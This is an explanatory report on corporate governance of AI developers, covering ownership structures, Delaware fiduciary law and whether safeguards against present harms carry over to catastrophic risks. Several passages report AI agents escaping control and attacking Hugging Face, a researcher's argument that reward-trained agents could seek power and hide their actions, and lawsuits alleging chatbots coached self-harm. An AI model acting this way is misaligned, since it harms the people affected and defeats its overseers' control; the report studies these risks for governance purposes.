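# Corporate governance of AI developers for present harms and catastrophic risks

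## How companies are governed and what AI developers put at risk

Corporate governance determines who chooses a company's leaders, what those leaders may decide, and who can hold them to account. For companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), it now concerns safety as well as money. Some of these companies think their systems could do very great harm, and they have set up their own rules and bodies to stop harmful decisions in time. These include charters with a public purpose, trusts that elect directors, safety committees, auditors and written safety policies. Most attention goes to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

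Scholars often define the subject more widely. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) include all the ways in which people manage, operate, regulate and finance a corporation, so their definition covers employees, journalists and governments as well as directors. They reject the view that a company's only aim should be to maximise its shareholders' profit, but acknowledge that not everyone in the field agrees. Readers who think profit should be the only aim will see less need for most of these measures.

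### Who decides what

Shareholders own the company, but they seldom decide anything about its products. They elect the directors, vote on a few large matters such as a merger or a change to the charter (the company's founding rules), and can pass resolutions, which in the United States usually advise the board without binding it. The directors form the board, which is ultimately responsible for the company, sets its strategy, and appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The chief executive runs the company through managers, who write policies, set up review processes, and hire and promote. Researchers and engineers make many decisions themselves, because nobody above them can specify every choice that goes into a model.

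Shareholders do not vote on release decisions, meaning decisions to make a new model available to the public or for use inside the company. The board may make these decisions itself or leave them to the chief executive, and whoever decides will rely on test results that staff produced and managers summarised.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum divide the life of an AI system into four phases: research and design, testing, putting the system into production, and running and monitoring it. They add that an effort to improve governance has no effect on any actual AI system unless it affects at least one of those phases. A charter or a trust can affect them only through directors, executives and staff, and it can fail at any of those points.

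### Two things that can go wrong

Managers know more about the company than directors do, and directors know more than shareholders. Managers and directors can use that gap to pursue their own aims, such as earning a bonus, building a reputation or beating a rival. Economists call this the agency problem, or principal–agent problem, in which the agent (here, management) does not do what the principal (here, the owners) wants.

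Amazon is a mild AI example of managers trying to keep a question from shareholders. In 2019 some shareholders worried that Rekognition, the company's facial recognition service, endangered civil rights and the value of their shares, and they asked the board to prohibit sales to government agencies. A resolution in 2020 asked for an independent study. Neither could have bound the company, but Amazon tried to prevent a vote until the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share markets, stopped it. Both resolutions then failed, so the managers did not defy a majority of the owners.

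The agency problem can be reversed at a developer with a public mission. If management answers to trustees or a charity, the concern is that it will gradually put profit ahead of the mission.

Even if managers did exactly what shareholders wanted, outsiders could still get hurt. An externality is a harm from market activity that market prices do not capture, so neither the seller nor the buyer has to pay for it. Clearview, a facial recognition company, collected personal photos that people had put online and used them as training data. Most of the people in the photos were neither its customers nor its shareholders. They had no vote in the company, and their loss of privacy did not appear in its accounts.

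Governments can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes, but a penalty that is small relative to its profits may not deter it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy violations. It made a profit of nearly $18.5 billion that year, and Cihon, Schuett and Baum remark that one could see such a fine as simply a cost of business. Very large harms are harder to make a company pay for, because its shareholders can generally lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a company caused damage worth many times its own value, it would go bankrupt and the victims would bear the remaining losses.

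Addressing one of these two problems can make the other worse. Giving shareholders more control over management helps with the agency problem, but it doesn't help people outside the company, and it may leave them worse off if the shareholders mainly want growth.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Present harms are harms that AI systems already cause, such as Clearview's use of people's photos. In another case, university researchers and Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, produced evidence of illegal discrimination in the housing advertisements that Facebook showed its users.

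Catastrophic risks are possible harms on a very large scale. In one scenario, a person without the necessary training makes and releases a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. In another, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Many writers call present harms "near-term" and catastrophic risks "long-term". Those names are misleading because some experts expect catastrophic risks soon, and present harms will not go away by themselves.

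Companies have become more open about the larger risks, at least in documents for investors. US rules require listed companies to disclose risks to their business, and in 2021 Cihon, Schuett and Baum found that AI took up only a small part of these disclosures at Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the documents for its first public share sale. Such a warning informs investors of the risks but does not oblige the company to do anything differently.

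### Who owns the developers

Ownership changed at several of the leading American developers in 2026.

- Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced, and it remains a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' money, the interests of those affected and a stated public purpose.
- OpenAI's commercial company is still private, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time, according to Neowin.
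- Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose founders held a majority of the votes in 2021 without owning a majority of the shares.
- Meta, then still named Facebook, had a similar structure in 2021.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and SpaceX then sold shares to the public in an offering that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts at $75 billion.

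At Anthropic, voting power is almost completely separate from financial stake. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a trust the right to elect a majority of the directors, and gives the seven co-founders a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally but no claim on profits. Amazon and Google own about 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock, according to Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*, but their class of shares has no general vote.

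OpenAI's percentages are less certain. The Foundation held about 26 percent in October 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47. These stakes have probably shrunk, because the company raised $122 billion in March 2026 and reportedly another $11 billion in November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027.

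### What the measures act on

The textbook rule that majority shareholders pick the board is therefore a poor guide to these companies. Someone who wants to restrain one of them can apply pressure at several points other than its majority shareholders.

| What the measure acts on | Typical form | Problem it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | A trust or nonprofit with the right to elect them | Externality |
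| What directors must weigh | A charter with a public purpose | Externality |
| Who may block a release | A board safety committee with power to delay or stop a model | Both |
| Who checks the controls | Risk officers, internal auditors, outside assessors | Agency |
| What the company promises in public | A written safety framework, reports of incidents | Both |
| Who may speak up | Protected channels for staff, rules against retaliation | Agency |

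Trusts and charters change what directors are meant to achieve, while auditors and protected channels for staff change what directors know. A company can easily have one without the other. Directors chosen for their concern for the public will still approve a dangerous model if nobody tells them about the bad test result, and a board that cares only about revenue will do little with an excellent audit report. People with the power to block a release need both a reason to use it and enough information to know when they should.

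Charters also leave much unspecified. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that corporate law is poorly suited to guide directors specifically on AI's effects, and that AI regulation and industry standards must supply the detail.

### Who can press on a company

Formal bodies only partly determine what a company does. Cihon, Schuett and Baum describe nine kinds of actors that can influence how a corporation handles AI. Three are inside the company (managers, workers and investors) and six are outside it (business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments).

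Managers can influence a company most directly, since they write its policies and can turn them into routine. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in phases because it feared harmful uses, and it reviewed the social effects of each release before deciding on the next. The decision drew on a charter OpenAI had published the year before. The approach also had some influence outside OpenAI. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies and nonprofits, began work on guidelines for publishing risky research and advised the software company Salesforce on releasing its own model.

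Workers can refuse work, leak information and organise. In 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed, probably with help from inside Google, that the company was helping the US Department of Defense classify drone video under the name Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and management announced that Google would leave the project. A leak to The Intercept the same year exposed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Over 1,000 employees signed a letter, and Google later ended the project.

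Similar letters failed at Amazon. Hundreds of employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, and about 6,000 asked it to stop using AI for oil extraction, which a shareholder resolution also called for. Management continued both, so the number of signatures evidently does not decide the outcome. Cihon, Schuett and Baum give more weight to how willing management is to listen and how hard the staff are to replace. AI specialists had leverage in 2021 because they were scarce, but according to the survey, this leverage could fade as more people trained in the field.

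Investors have less power in practice than on paper. They can replace the board, but such fights are expensive and rare. One study counted 205 campaigns by activist investors across all industries in 2019, which won 76 board seats. At Alphabet, a group of investors proposed a board committee to oversee risks to society, but the proposal failed, partly because the founders did not support it. Buyers of Anthropic's public shares are in much the same position. In its filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, the company tells them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a shareholder vote.

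Business partners may have more leverage than shareholders because they hold contracts. Seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought about $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares alongside the public sale. Zinner notes that five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, and suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Suppliers may be able to use these terms to pressure Anthropic, though the terms don't show that any supplier has done so, let alone for safety.

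Facial recognition is the fullest case of pressure from further outside a company. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against Amazon's sales of facial recognition software to governments, citing research on bias in the software, and later reported that the campaign had not succeeded. In 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. IBM announced that it would stop selling the technology to police, and Amazon and Microsoft soon followed. Microsoft's president acknowledged the steps the other two had taken. By then there had been research, protests and the example of competitors, and it is impossible to tell from this case which of them was decisive.

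Some outside pressure on AI developers is likely to be weaker for catastrophic risks than for present harms. Insurers could demand safeguards from AI companies, as they have for cybersecurity, but they struggle to price new or extreme risks. Journalists tend to write about things that have happened, so a danger that has not yet caused an incident gets less coverage.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum acknowledge that their survey is qualitative and incomplete, that it concentrates on large companies in the United States and Europe, and that its cases are to some extent a convenience sample, meaning the ones that were easiest to find. A summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2021), where Baum worked, adds that the paper does not try to evaluate how effective any particular intervention is. The institute also corrected an error in the paper, noting that academics publish substantially more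 AI research than corporate researchers, not the reverse. The survey therefore shows that each kind of actor has sometimes influenced a company, but not how often. Cihon, Schuett and Baum also deliberately favoured near-term cases, where there was something to observe, and left the governance of far more capable systems mostly to later research.

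## Can the same measures serve present harms and catastrophic risks?

Measures that help with biased facial recognition or loss of privacy may do nothing against an engineered pathogen or an AI system that nobody can shut down. But a developer has only one board and a limited number of people to test its models, so it needs to know whether one set of measures can address both kinds of harm or it needs two.

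### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

AI experts were divided over whether to focus on present or future AI well before ChatGPT. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) distinguished "presentists", who wanted attention to go to existing AI and its effects, from "futurists", who wanted it to go to radically transformative AI that might come later. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that worry about an existential threat was a distraction from real problems such as sexism and racism in machine-learning systems. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Many futurists reasoned that future people count as much as living ones and could far outnumber them, so they saw problems that affect only the present as trivial.

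Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the two labels run together four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the problem come from today's systems or from much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** do the effects arrive at once or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** do people understand the problem fairly well, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity:** how large could the harm be?

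An AI problem can be near-term in the capabilities it involves but long-term in its impact, and both are matters of degree. For example, existing applications that need large amounts of data could change what people expect of privacy for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that researchers neglected such problems because neither the near-term nor the long-term camp considered them its own.

The labels also led people to talk past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom by arguing that superhuman AI was no threat because few experts in a survey expected it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, their actual disagreement was about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

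Certainty and extremity cause the most trouble for a company. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between working on well-understood problems and working on potentially enormous ones may be a central driver of the divide. A board faces the same tension when it weighs a documented harm to some users against an unproven chance of harm to millions.

### A catastrophe that may not be far off

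Christiano (2026), an AI safety researcher, wrote *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* as he was becoming a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. He wrote that there is a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which he put at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He said these numbers express his subjective beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

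Christiano's reasoning starts with the full automation of AI research, which he thinks could take anywhere from several months to several years. OpenAI has predicted that its systems might be able to fully automate it within 18 months. Once the research is automated, each improvement in training would produce more and better automated researchers, who would make further improvements. Christiano thinks this loop might produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago.

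Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. Christiano argues that this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done, and that recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical. If developers build superintelligent systems without more robust ways to keep them pursuing the goals people intend, he expects humanity to lose control of them permanently, and then most people could die.

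Christiano calls the existing evidence on the feedback loop very uncertain, and many readers will find his 15 percent estimate much too high. The estimate doesn't rebut the objection that such risks are speculative, but anyone who accepts part of his reasoning can't dismiss them as far off. A director who accepts it has to prepare for both present and catastrophic harms within the same few years.

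In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The attack was both a present harm and a small example of the loss of control that Christiano fears.

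### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Several scholars have tried to reconcile the two camps. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) argues that the two sets of issues have many connections and are wrongly seen as separate. Baum proposed distinguishing instead between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who develop it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could then work together on social norms among researchers, technical research that makes any AI system safer, and public policy.

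Baum's argument about norms applies most directly to companies. Researchers who get used to caring about the effects of today's systems may do the same with more powerful ones. Baum therefore thought it could be sensible to emphasise present harms, which are easier to interest people in. To support his claim that such norms last, he compares them with norms against slavery, racism and sexism. The analogy is hopeful, but it tells us little about whether a developer's staff would keep to a norm when a launch looked very profitable.

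*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a rule without settling their reasons for it. The paper recommends such agreements where a disagreement looks hard to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent, and it cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement they made possible. In AI, one person might want researchers to take more care over publishing risky work because of fraud and misinformation, and another because of what advanced systems could eventually do. Similarly, two directors could vote for the same audit unit even if one is worried about harm to teenagers and the other about pathogens.

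They also cite two historical cases. In 2003, a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology reduced that field's debate to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Both cases concern experts' influence on governments, so they are weak evidence about how company boards make decisions.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can break down when a new question exposes underlying differences, or cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, people may agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, without specifying the tests a product must pass. A committee charter that requires its members to "oversee safety" has this weakness, because the members may not discover what they disagree about until they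 have to decide whether the next ten testers should be clinicians or virologists.

### Do both kinds of harm have the same causes?

The argument for shared measures inside a company is mainly that present harms and catastrophic risks come from the same release decisions, made under the same commercial pressure, and that outsiders lack the information to check those decisions. If so, a governance body that improves the decisions, reduces the pressure or gives outsiders more information reduces both kinds of harm, whichever its members care about more.

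American states made a similar argument when they sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued in June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), and California sued in November. The October suits rely on consumer protection law (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies. They contend that OpenAI could have foreseen these harms, and that it undermined safety for profit while leading people to think its testing was adequate. Idaho also alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

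The eight states' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Bernard and Hendrix note, the states share counsel and large passages of their complaints are identical. Lawyers also have good reason to include every harm they can connect to a defendant. These are allegations, and OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and has found nothing else close to the July incident. Still, the suits are useful for testing each part of the argument.

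A single general-purpose model can talk to a distressed teenager and answer questions about viruses, so one launch can create both present harms and catastrophic risks. But a committee that rules only on public launches would have had no chance to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on experimental models during testing. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. Companies can also change a chatbot's tone or minimum age long after launch. An article in Lawfare argues that serious AI harms, present or future, call for regulatory oversight at every major stage from design to fine-tuning after release. The same reasoning applies to oversight within a company.

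Developers face the same commercial pressure in both cases, though it works somewhat differently in each. Florida's attorney general alleged that OpenAI put profits over users' safety to win an AI "arms race" (Washington Examiner, *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, 2026), and California blames a culture that puts growth first. With a chatbot, a harmful feature may also be one that users like. The October suits describe chatbots that pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on the vulnerable. A board can remove such a feature, accept the loss of revenue and protect its own users. But if it delays a powerful model, the company's rivals can carry on building theirs. Christiano thinks developers can do a lot alone, including slowing down, but that only domestic and international coordination could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

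The best-supported part of the argument is that outsiders lack information about both present harms and catastrophic risks. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the Hugging Face attack. California alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, though the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. On the consumer side, the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT.

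Outsiders can try out a public chatbot but not an experimental model, and by California's account even OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Better information would therefore help with both kinds of harm, and probably more with catastrophic risks, because so much of the evidence about them is inside the company.

### Where the two kinds of harm differ

Even if present harms and catastrophic risks had the same causes, companies would have to learn about them differently. Present harms leave complaints, court cases and statistics. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. In October Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported that some of these protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product. Fixing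 a product this way is slow, and people can suffer in the meantime, but a company can repeat the process. It may not get a second attempt after a dangerous pathogen is released or people permanently lose control of an AI system.

Near misses fill part of the gap, because a company that notices eighty losses of control can count and investigate them. Stix and Maas note, however, that while some people see the failures of current systems as small-scale demonstrations of future control problems, others may find that extrapolation unwarranted. Biological misuse is even harder to assess, because a test can measure how much a model helps with a task but not how many people would want that help for an attack.

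Present harms and catastrophic risks also require different expertise. Someone who can judge how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal sixteen-year-old will rarely be able to judge whether a laboratory protocol is dangerous, and experts in either area are unlikely to know how to contain a large group of AI agents. This is a serious objection to using the same testers for everything. It matters less for a board, which relies on specialists in most areas anyway and mainly needs to know whom to ask and when the answer is evasive.

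Limited attention is a harder problem to solve. Baum hoped that more concern for society would help both camps, since "a rising tide lifts all boats", and Stix and Maas warn against treating policymakers' attention as zero-sum. Events in 2026 partly support them, because Iowa's attorney general led the demand for answers about the hacking and two months later sued over harm to children. Inside a company, however, testers have limited time, so work on pathogens leaves less time for work on self-harm.

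Large companies routinely rank very different risks by likelihood and severity, then decide whether to accept each one, reduce it, insure against it or stop the activity. For loss of control, the likelihood is only someone's judgement. A director who accepts Christiano's 15 percent estimate will rank the deaths of most of humanity above everything else, while one who thinks the number has no basis may leave the risk off the list. A company can avoid having this argument at every meeting by giving each kind of harm its own testers and budget and having all the testers report to the same committee.

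### Two cases

Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to end their life, and another model, in tests before release, gives a person with no laboratory training real help in making a biological weapon. How much would each of the usual governance measures help in these two cases?

Directors who answer to a trust or nonprofit, and whose charter gives them a public purpose, can accept a loss of revenue to prevent either present or catastrophic harm to people who own no shares. Preventing present harms might mean that users spend less time with a developer's chatbot, while preventing a catastrophe might mean losing months to a competitor or withholding some of a model's capabilities. Neither the trust nor the charter determines how much weight to give one harm against the other.

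A committee that can block a release is most valuable in the weapon case, because the test result arrives before launch and, after launch, a single malicious user could be enough to cause the harm. Tests before release would also catch some of the chatbot's failures, but others may appear only after long conversations with particular users, so the committee also needs the power to change or withdraw a product that millions of people already use.

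Internal auditors can ask nearly the same things of both companies, namely whether staff ran the tests the company promised and whether any bad result reached the directors unaltered. The states accuse OpenAI of giving the public false assurance about its testing, and auditors with full access could check such an accusation whether the test concerned self-harm or hacking. Outside assessors can work under the same access rules, although the company would have to hire different people for each subject.

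Protected channels for staff to raise concerns also help in both cases, because employees are likely to see a worrying result before anyone else. The weapon case needs more secrecy, since publishing exactly what the model explained could help an attacker.

Most written safety frameworks cover only catastrophic risks, so one would normally cover the weapon test but not the suicide. A company could write a similar policy for self-harm, with named tests and a person responsible for each, but the policy would need different thresholds. The company might track how often its chatbot responds badly to users at risk and require that rate to fall. For weapons, it would have to set a level of assistance that it will not allow at all.

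The remedies the states want divide in a similar way. Some are penalties for each violation, which work for harms that a court can count, while a pause in testing is meant for a danger that has not yet materialised. The eight October suits seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in the testing of advanced models.

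| Measure | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Directors chosen by a trust or nonprofit; a charter with a public purpose | Fully | Directors can give up revenue to prevent either harm |
| Internal audit | Fully | Auditors check whether staff ran the promised tests and reported the results |
| Protected channels for staff | Fully | Employees see early warnings of both, though weapon details need more secrecy |
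| Committee with power to block a release | Partly | Chatbots also need changes after launch, and loss of control can begin during testing |
| Outside assessors | Partly | The same access rules work, but the experts differ |
| Written safety framework | Partly | The format works for both, but the tests and thresholds do not |
| Reports of complaints and incidents | Partly | Present harms leave many records; catastrophic risks leave near misses at best |
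| Age limits and parental controls | Not at all | They protect young users and do nothing to stop an adult making a weapon |
| Compensation and product fixes after harm | Not at all | They come too late for a catastrophe |

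## What company law lets directors weigh and who can enforce it

Whether shareholders could sue a board for delaying a profitable model, or people who fear the model could force a delay, depends on the law of the state where the company is registered. For Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company, that state is Delaware.

Directors of Delaware companies owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. Under the business judgment rule, a court upholds almost any decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal conflict of interest. Delaware also lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

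| | Ordinary Delaware company | Delaware public benefit corporation | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors may consider | Anything that could plausibly serve shareholders in the long run | Shareholders' money, the people affected and the stated public benefit | Anything that serves the charitable purpose |
| What they must consider | Shareholders' interests | All three of the above | The charitable purpose |
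| How far courts defer | Very far, unless directors had a conflict or acted in bad faith | Equally far, and the statute itself demands it | Far on ordinary decisions, less if the board abandons the purpose |
| Who may sue | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | Shareholders with 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed | The attorney general, fellow directors or trustees, and some donors |

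### Ordinary companies and charities

Yosifon (2026), in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, regards it as settled that directors of an ordinary company must run it for its shareholders and may not sacrifice profit for any other goal. Other legal scholars think judges have mostly stated this rule in passing, and that nobody can enforce a duty to maximise profit while courts defer to boards.

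The dispute has limited practical importance because a board can nearly always argue that caution serves long-run profit. Directors run into legal trouble when they openly disclaim that aim. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a defensive plan that the founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, had adopted to keep eBay, a minority shareholder, from gaining influence. The founders had told the court that they ran Craigslist as a community service. The court held that directors of a for-profit company cannot defend a policy whose stated purpose is not to increase the company's value for its shareholders.

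A charity has no shareholders. Its board is responsible for upholding the mission, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains, and may not pay profits to owners. The directors can therefore turn down revenue without an elaborate justification, although they may not waste the charity's assets. But a charity can't sell shares, which is a serious handicap for a developer that needs billions of dollars to train models.

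### The balancing duty

The public benefit corporation is a compromise between the two. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such a company to balance the three interests in the table. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the public benefit in the company's charter as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

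The statute requires directors to balance the three interests but assigns no weights to them. Directors satisfy their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in that decision. Unless a director has a conflict, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purpose of deciding whether the charter can shield the director from damages. The statute lets a company that wants a stronger duty provide otherwise in its charter.

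People outside the company cannot enforce the balancing duty. The same statute provides that directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit, so a teenager harmed by a chatbot could sue the company over a defective product but could not sue its directors for breaching the balancing duty. In an ordinary Delaware company, according to Open Casebook, a shareholder needs no minimum holding to bring a derivative suit, meaning a suit on the company's behalf. To enforce the balancing duty, however, shareholders must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

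Two percent of OpenAI would be worth about $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that Deutscher reported in November. Only a handful of investors could reach that threshold alone, though the statute lets several combine their holdings. At Anthropic, which has listed its shares, $2 million of stock would be enough. OpenAI's threshold would also fall to $2 million if it lists its shares as planned.

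The statute also requires the company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

Nevada, unlike Delaware, lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) recounts that xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation for about a year before it returned to the ordinary corporate form. An outside enforcer is of limited use if a company can avoid it by changing its legal form.

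### The duty to watch for central risks

Directors can also do harm by never asking whether a product is dangerous. Delaware's duty of oversight addresses this, and it applies to both ordinary companies and public benefit corporations.

The duty of oversight began with a case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over unlawful payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments. In *Caremark* (1996), the court approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but it reasoned that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to its attention. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted that reasoning in 2006 and treated a breach as disloyalty. Directors are liable if they make no real attempt to set up reporting or consciously ignore the reports they receive, but not if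 they are merely careless. Because a breach involves bad faith, the company's charter cannot protect them from damages.

For years shareholders almost always lost these cases at the outset. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them more credible. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders, managers had received repeated warnings, but the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report problems. Blue Bell pointed out that it had dealt with food regulators. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that complying with regulations did not show that the board itself was overseeing food safety, which was critical to a company that made only ice cream.

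The *Boeing* decision (2021) applied the same reasoning to aircraft, after two 737 MAX crashes within five months killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee or regular process for monitoring aircraft safety, and that it treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The court let them proceed on both grounds. Neither ruling found the directors liable, because the judges assumed the shareholders' allegations were true and decided only whether the suit could continue. Boeing's case then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

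A developer's board should therefore have a regular way to hear about failed safety tests and agents that escape control. But directors who hear such a warning, discuss it and launch anyway have probably met the duty, which *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* says "requires attention without specifying conclusions".

It is harder to tell from these cases whether the duty covers harm that costs shareholders nothing, because although people died in two of them, the plaintiffs were shareholders seeking compensation for the company's losses, and any money goes to the company. If a lawful product hurts strangers and the company loses nothing, shareholders have no loss to recover. But directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even when doing so is profitable. The duty therefore covers harm to outsiders only if the harm is also illegal or expensive for the company.

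Lawsuits by victims can make harming users expensive. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenage user, and awarded damages of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. The sums are trivial for either company, but similar claims could follow. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that a board can't dismiss such a verdict as ordinary business risk, and that users' safety therefore becomes a central concern that directors must monitor. In a suit against OpenAI, the Raine family alleges that the company overrode its safety team's request for more testing time in order to launch before a competitor. The paper
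 treats this allegation as a warning sign of the kind that mattered in *Marchand*.

This argument is more persuasive for present harms than for catastrophic risks, which have not produced a series of verdicts. A company that warns investors of existential risks, as Anthropic did, would still find it awkward to tell a judge that those risks were peripheral. But both *Marchand* and *Boeing* reached court after people had died, and a lawsuit filed after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

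### A 90-day delay under each legal form

Suppose a developer worth $60 billion has a new model ready, and its safety staff ask for another 90 days to fix a problem. The model would bring in $10 million a day, so the delay would cost $900 million in revenue, or $450 million in profit after running costs. Staff estimate a 2 percent chance of a serious incident if the company launches now and 0.5 percent if it waits. An incident would cost the company $5 billion and people outside it another $40 billion that they could not recover.

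Waiting reduces the chance of an incident by 1.5 percentage points. Shareholders gain $75 million from the lower risk (1.5 percent of $5 billion) but lose $450 million in profit, so on average they are $375 million worse off. People outside the company gain an average of $600 million (1.5 percent of $40 billion), so the delay has an overall net benefit of $225 million.

In an ordinary company, directors who put that reasoning in their minutes would be admitting that they gave away $375 million of the shareholders' money. They would have a stronger defense if they questioned the assumption that an incident would cost the company $5 billion. Waiting benefits shareholders if the cost is at least $30 billion, half the company's value, and a board could honestly believe that lawsuits and departing customers would do that much damage. A judge applying the business judgment rule would not redo the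 board's calculation.

If the board refused to delay, any shareholder could sue, but the directors would answer that they had read the warning and chosen the more profitable course. An oversight claim would probably fail as well, because the warning reached them. It would have a better chance if managers had kept the test result from a board that had never asked for such results, or if the directors knew the launch was illegal.

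The directors of a public benefit corporation can record their real reason for waiting, which is that the $600 million in expected harm to the public outweighed the $375 million for shareholders. A shareholder who objected would have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person could have agreed with their decision.

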